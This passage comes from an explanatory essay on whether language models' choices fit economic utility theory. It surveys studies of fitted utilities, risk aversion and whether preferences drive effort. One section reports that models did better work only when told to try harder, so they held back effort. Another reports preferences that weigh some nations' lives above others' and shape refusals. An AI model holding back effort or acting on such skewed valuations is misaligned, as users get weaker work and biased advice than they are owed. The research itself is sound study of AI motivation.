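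Reading the scores can therefore reveal a preference that doesn't show in the letters. But it can't reveal a gap, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. To find gaps, researchers would have to let models answer that they can't rank the options, then check whether a small improvement to one option changes that answer.

After correcting for letters, Buchanan and Foster found that every model ranked a portfolio above one with a lower return and higher risk. Cycles were rare. When two choices implied a third, every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku made the implied choice at least 95 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku made it 86 per cent of the time.

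The strength of the preferences was less stable. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. Under the Boltzmann rule, adding it should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, provided their utilities stay the same. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. On an index where 1 means no change, the models' averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. An index of 0.920 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.122 to a factor of about 15.

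This matters for fitted utilities because the distances between them are calculated from such odds. If a model prefers A to B by 4 to 1, the Boltzmann rule puts their utilities ln 4 = 1.39 apart. If an inferior third option changes the odds to 2 to 1, the distance halves to 0.69, although the model still prefers A. Mazeika and colleagues always offered two outcomes at a time, so their fit couldn't show whether a third option would change the distances.

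### Do the numbers work for gambles?

The courier's choice frequencies put arriving late (L) halfway between missing the delivery (M) and arriving early (E), but his choices between gambles put it 0.8 of the way from M to E. Numbers fitted to choice frequencies therefore need a separate test before we can treat them as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues ran such a test. They added lotteries to the list, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, fitted a utility to each lottery from the models' choices, and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's prizes. For the courier, we would add "a 50 per cent chance of E, otherwise M". Its expected utility is 0.5, the same as L's utility, so he should pick the lottery and L equally often. He would usually pick L, so the lottery's fitted utility would be below 0.5 and he would fail the test.

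The average error was smaller in more capable models. The fitting method doesn't guarantee this, so it supports the claim that choice frequencies and choices between gambles come closer to sharing one utility scale as models improve. But the average error can be small even when the scale is wrong. Suppose the utilities that govern a model's choices between gambles are the squares of the fitted ones. An even chance of prizes with fitted utilities of 0.8 and 1 will then get a fitted utility of 0.906, almost the same as the expected 0.9. An even chance of prizes with fitted utilities of 0 and 1 will get 0.707 instead of 0.5. Lotteries whose prizes differ widely in utility therefore test the scale better.

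A capable model might also pass by doing the arithmetic. To address this, Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries without stated probabilities. They compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with those of wins by individual Democratic candidates, and again found smaller errors in more capable models. This is like Jeffrey's rule that the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true. The comparison is only as good as the probabilities assigned to the candidates. If we could choose these freely, any utility between the highest and lowest candidate utilities would fit.

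They also wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two results. They tried to explain the utilities of the starting situations by assigning rewards to the results. These rewards fitted better in larger models. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The utilities of the starting situations seem to reflect what usually follows from them, as the value of a state does in a Markov decision process.

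The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts up to five years later. Its answers, however, closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, like the courier's when he decided to stay in bed. An exponential curve, which has a constant discount rate, fitted them poorly.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four lottery axioms with questionnaires. Models that wrote out their reasoning first satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. The researchers concluded that models which don't reason first are unsuitable for economic settings, because they often fail basic requirements of rationality. Buchanan and Foster got more favourable results from models that didn't reason first, but they corrected for letters and asked only about portfolios.

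Tak and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When it reasoned before choosing, it nearly always took a gamble if the expected payoff was higher than the guaranteed amount and otherwise turned it down, so its utility for money was close to a straight line over the amounts tested. But it tended to prefer a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. If it kept this preference when the unknown gamble's winning and losing outcomes were swapped, no assignment of probabilities could explain both choices, as with Ellsberg's urn. A model can therefore come close to maximising expected utility when the odds are known and still violate Savage's postulates when they aren't.

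Its attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told it to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however favourable the odds. But its answers satisfied the axioms nearly as often as before. Its choices under this prompt are better described by a different utility function than by random mistakes, which again suggests that we should attribute the function to a model and a prompt together.

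Buchanan and Foster found that all 12 of their models were averse to risk. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in per cent, has utility

V = m − b(s² + m²),

where a higher b means more aversion to risk. The standard deviation measures how widely returns vary, and s² + m² is the average of the squared return. V is therefore the expected value of the return minus b times its square, so the formula is a form of expected utility.

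The estimates of b ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another has an expected return of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. With Qwen's estimate, the formula gives them utilities of 5.6 and 6.9, so Qwen should prefer the riskier one. With Ministral's, the utilities are 4.4 and −1.4, so Ministral should prefer the safer one. An investor who lets a model choose may therefore get a different portfolio depending on which model she uses.

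The formula fitted most of the models' choices well, but this fit doesn't test the independence axiom. The questions gave average returns and standard deviations, not the probabilities of particular returns, so the researchers couldn't mix the same outcome into two lotteries and see whether a model's preference between them changed. They also note that a risk attitude measured with portfolios may not carry over to other decisions.

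Training can change these attitudes. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of b, and its later choices closely matched both. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were played by another language model using profiles drawn from US census data. The trained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of new questions, up from 73.2 per cent before training. Whether such training changes more than answers to similar questions depends on how much the fitted utilities influence a model's other behaviour.

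### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Mazeika and colleagues looked for this influence by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The ranking therefore carries over to a different kind of question, but the models only had to state a preference, without doing anything to obtain what they preferred.

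Mazeika and colleagues also found that simple formulas could predict the fitted utilities from the activity inside the networks. In larger models, the utilities predicted this way matched the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to them. They conclude that the models have genuine internal utilities. The result is some evidence for a mental-state interpretation over an "as if" one, because the network contains information about the ranking. But it doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose. To test that, researchers could alter the relevant activity and see whether the choices change as predicted.

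Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities act as motives. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved across various countries, religions and animal species. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fit, so these models had orderly preferences too.

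The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each task was presented as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for one in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without being told which outcome each piece was for.

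| Comparison | How often the first piece won, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for more effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could notice. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason first on the essay task didn't change the result.

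The models improved when told to try harder, so they had not been doing their best. A model that maximises expected utility, and for which effort has no disutility, would do its best for any prize it prefers to none. Such a model would work equally well for high-ranked and low-ranked prizes, but this can't explain why these models did so, because they were holding back effort.

A model's beliefs could still explain the result. The value of trying harder is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize. If a model treats the competition as fictional, or assumes that its effort won't affect who wins, even a highly valued prize gives it no reason to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that the models did worse work when the prizes were harmful, so they didn't ignore the prizes. But developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and a model could react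 to a description of harm without expecting its work to cause any. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate what the models value from what they believe, which is the same difficulty that arose with Savage's acts.

Fitted utilities predicted effort poorly in these tasks. The interval is consistent with an effect of a few percentage points, far below the 27-point effect of asking for effort. Zhou and Ackerman infer that worrying preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. They caution that they couldn't afford to test the latest frontier models, and that preferences might guide behaviour in situations they didn't try.

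Some preferences may matter even if they don't make a model work harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A charity that asks a model where to send aid is asking it to make a choice, much as Mazeika and colleagues did. If the model's advice gives Japanese lives ten times the weight of American ones, that is a problem for the charity even if the preference doesn't affect how hard the model works.

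### Prices on a user's behalf

A utility function fitted to a language model's answers can also describe somebody else's preferences, rather than any the model itself may have. Some programs give a model a description of a user's wishes, ask how much the user would pay for various things, and fit a utility function to the answers to estimate what the user wants.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such answers fit a single utility function in dollars. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The questions included how much the user would pay for an item and how much one offer's price would have to change for her to like it exactly as much as a second offer.

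Suppose that, according to a language model, a hotel guest would pay up to $500 for room A and $620 for room B. The hotel charges $450 for A and $550 for B. If the value of an offer to her is the value of the room minus its price, the offer of A is worth $50 and the offer of B is worth $70, so she would be indifferent if B cost $20 more. But if the model's answer to a direct comparison is that B would have to be $30 cheaper for her to be indifferent, no dollar values for the two rooms fit all its answers. A booking program would then choose B if it relied on the model's separate valuations and A if it relied on the direct comparison.

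Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency. They then looked for the dollar values that best fitted those averages. Across nine combinations of product and user description, five models failed the test in all nine and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it in four. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the best fit as a share of the listed price.

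| Product | Smallest error among the six models | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Apartments | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Hotel rooms | 18.9% | 44.9% |

The errors for hotels may be large partly because the researchers had only three room values to adjust to 23 average answers for each user description, compared with 19 flight values for 38 answers. The flight values could therefore fit inconsistent answers more closely, so the large hotel errors don't necessarily mean that models understand hotels less well.

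The two methods of comparing offers gave results that differed by more than chance would explain in 41.7 to 87.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent, so for many purposes either method would lead to the same choice. But a program that uses a measure of how much better one offer is could get quite different numbers if the question changed.

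The test assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to the user whatever she buys and however much she has already spent. Somebody on a tight budget might violate this assumption and still have consistent preferences. The experiment therefore rules out only utility functions of this form. It also doesn't test von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, since none of the questions involved gambles.

Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know which of a model's answers is closer to what a user would say. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the models may be no less consistent. The researchers suggest asking users both kinds of question about the same items to find out whether the models are less consistent than the users they represent.
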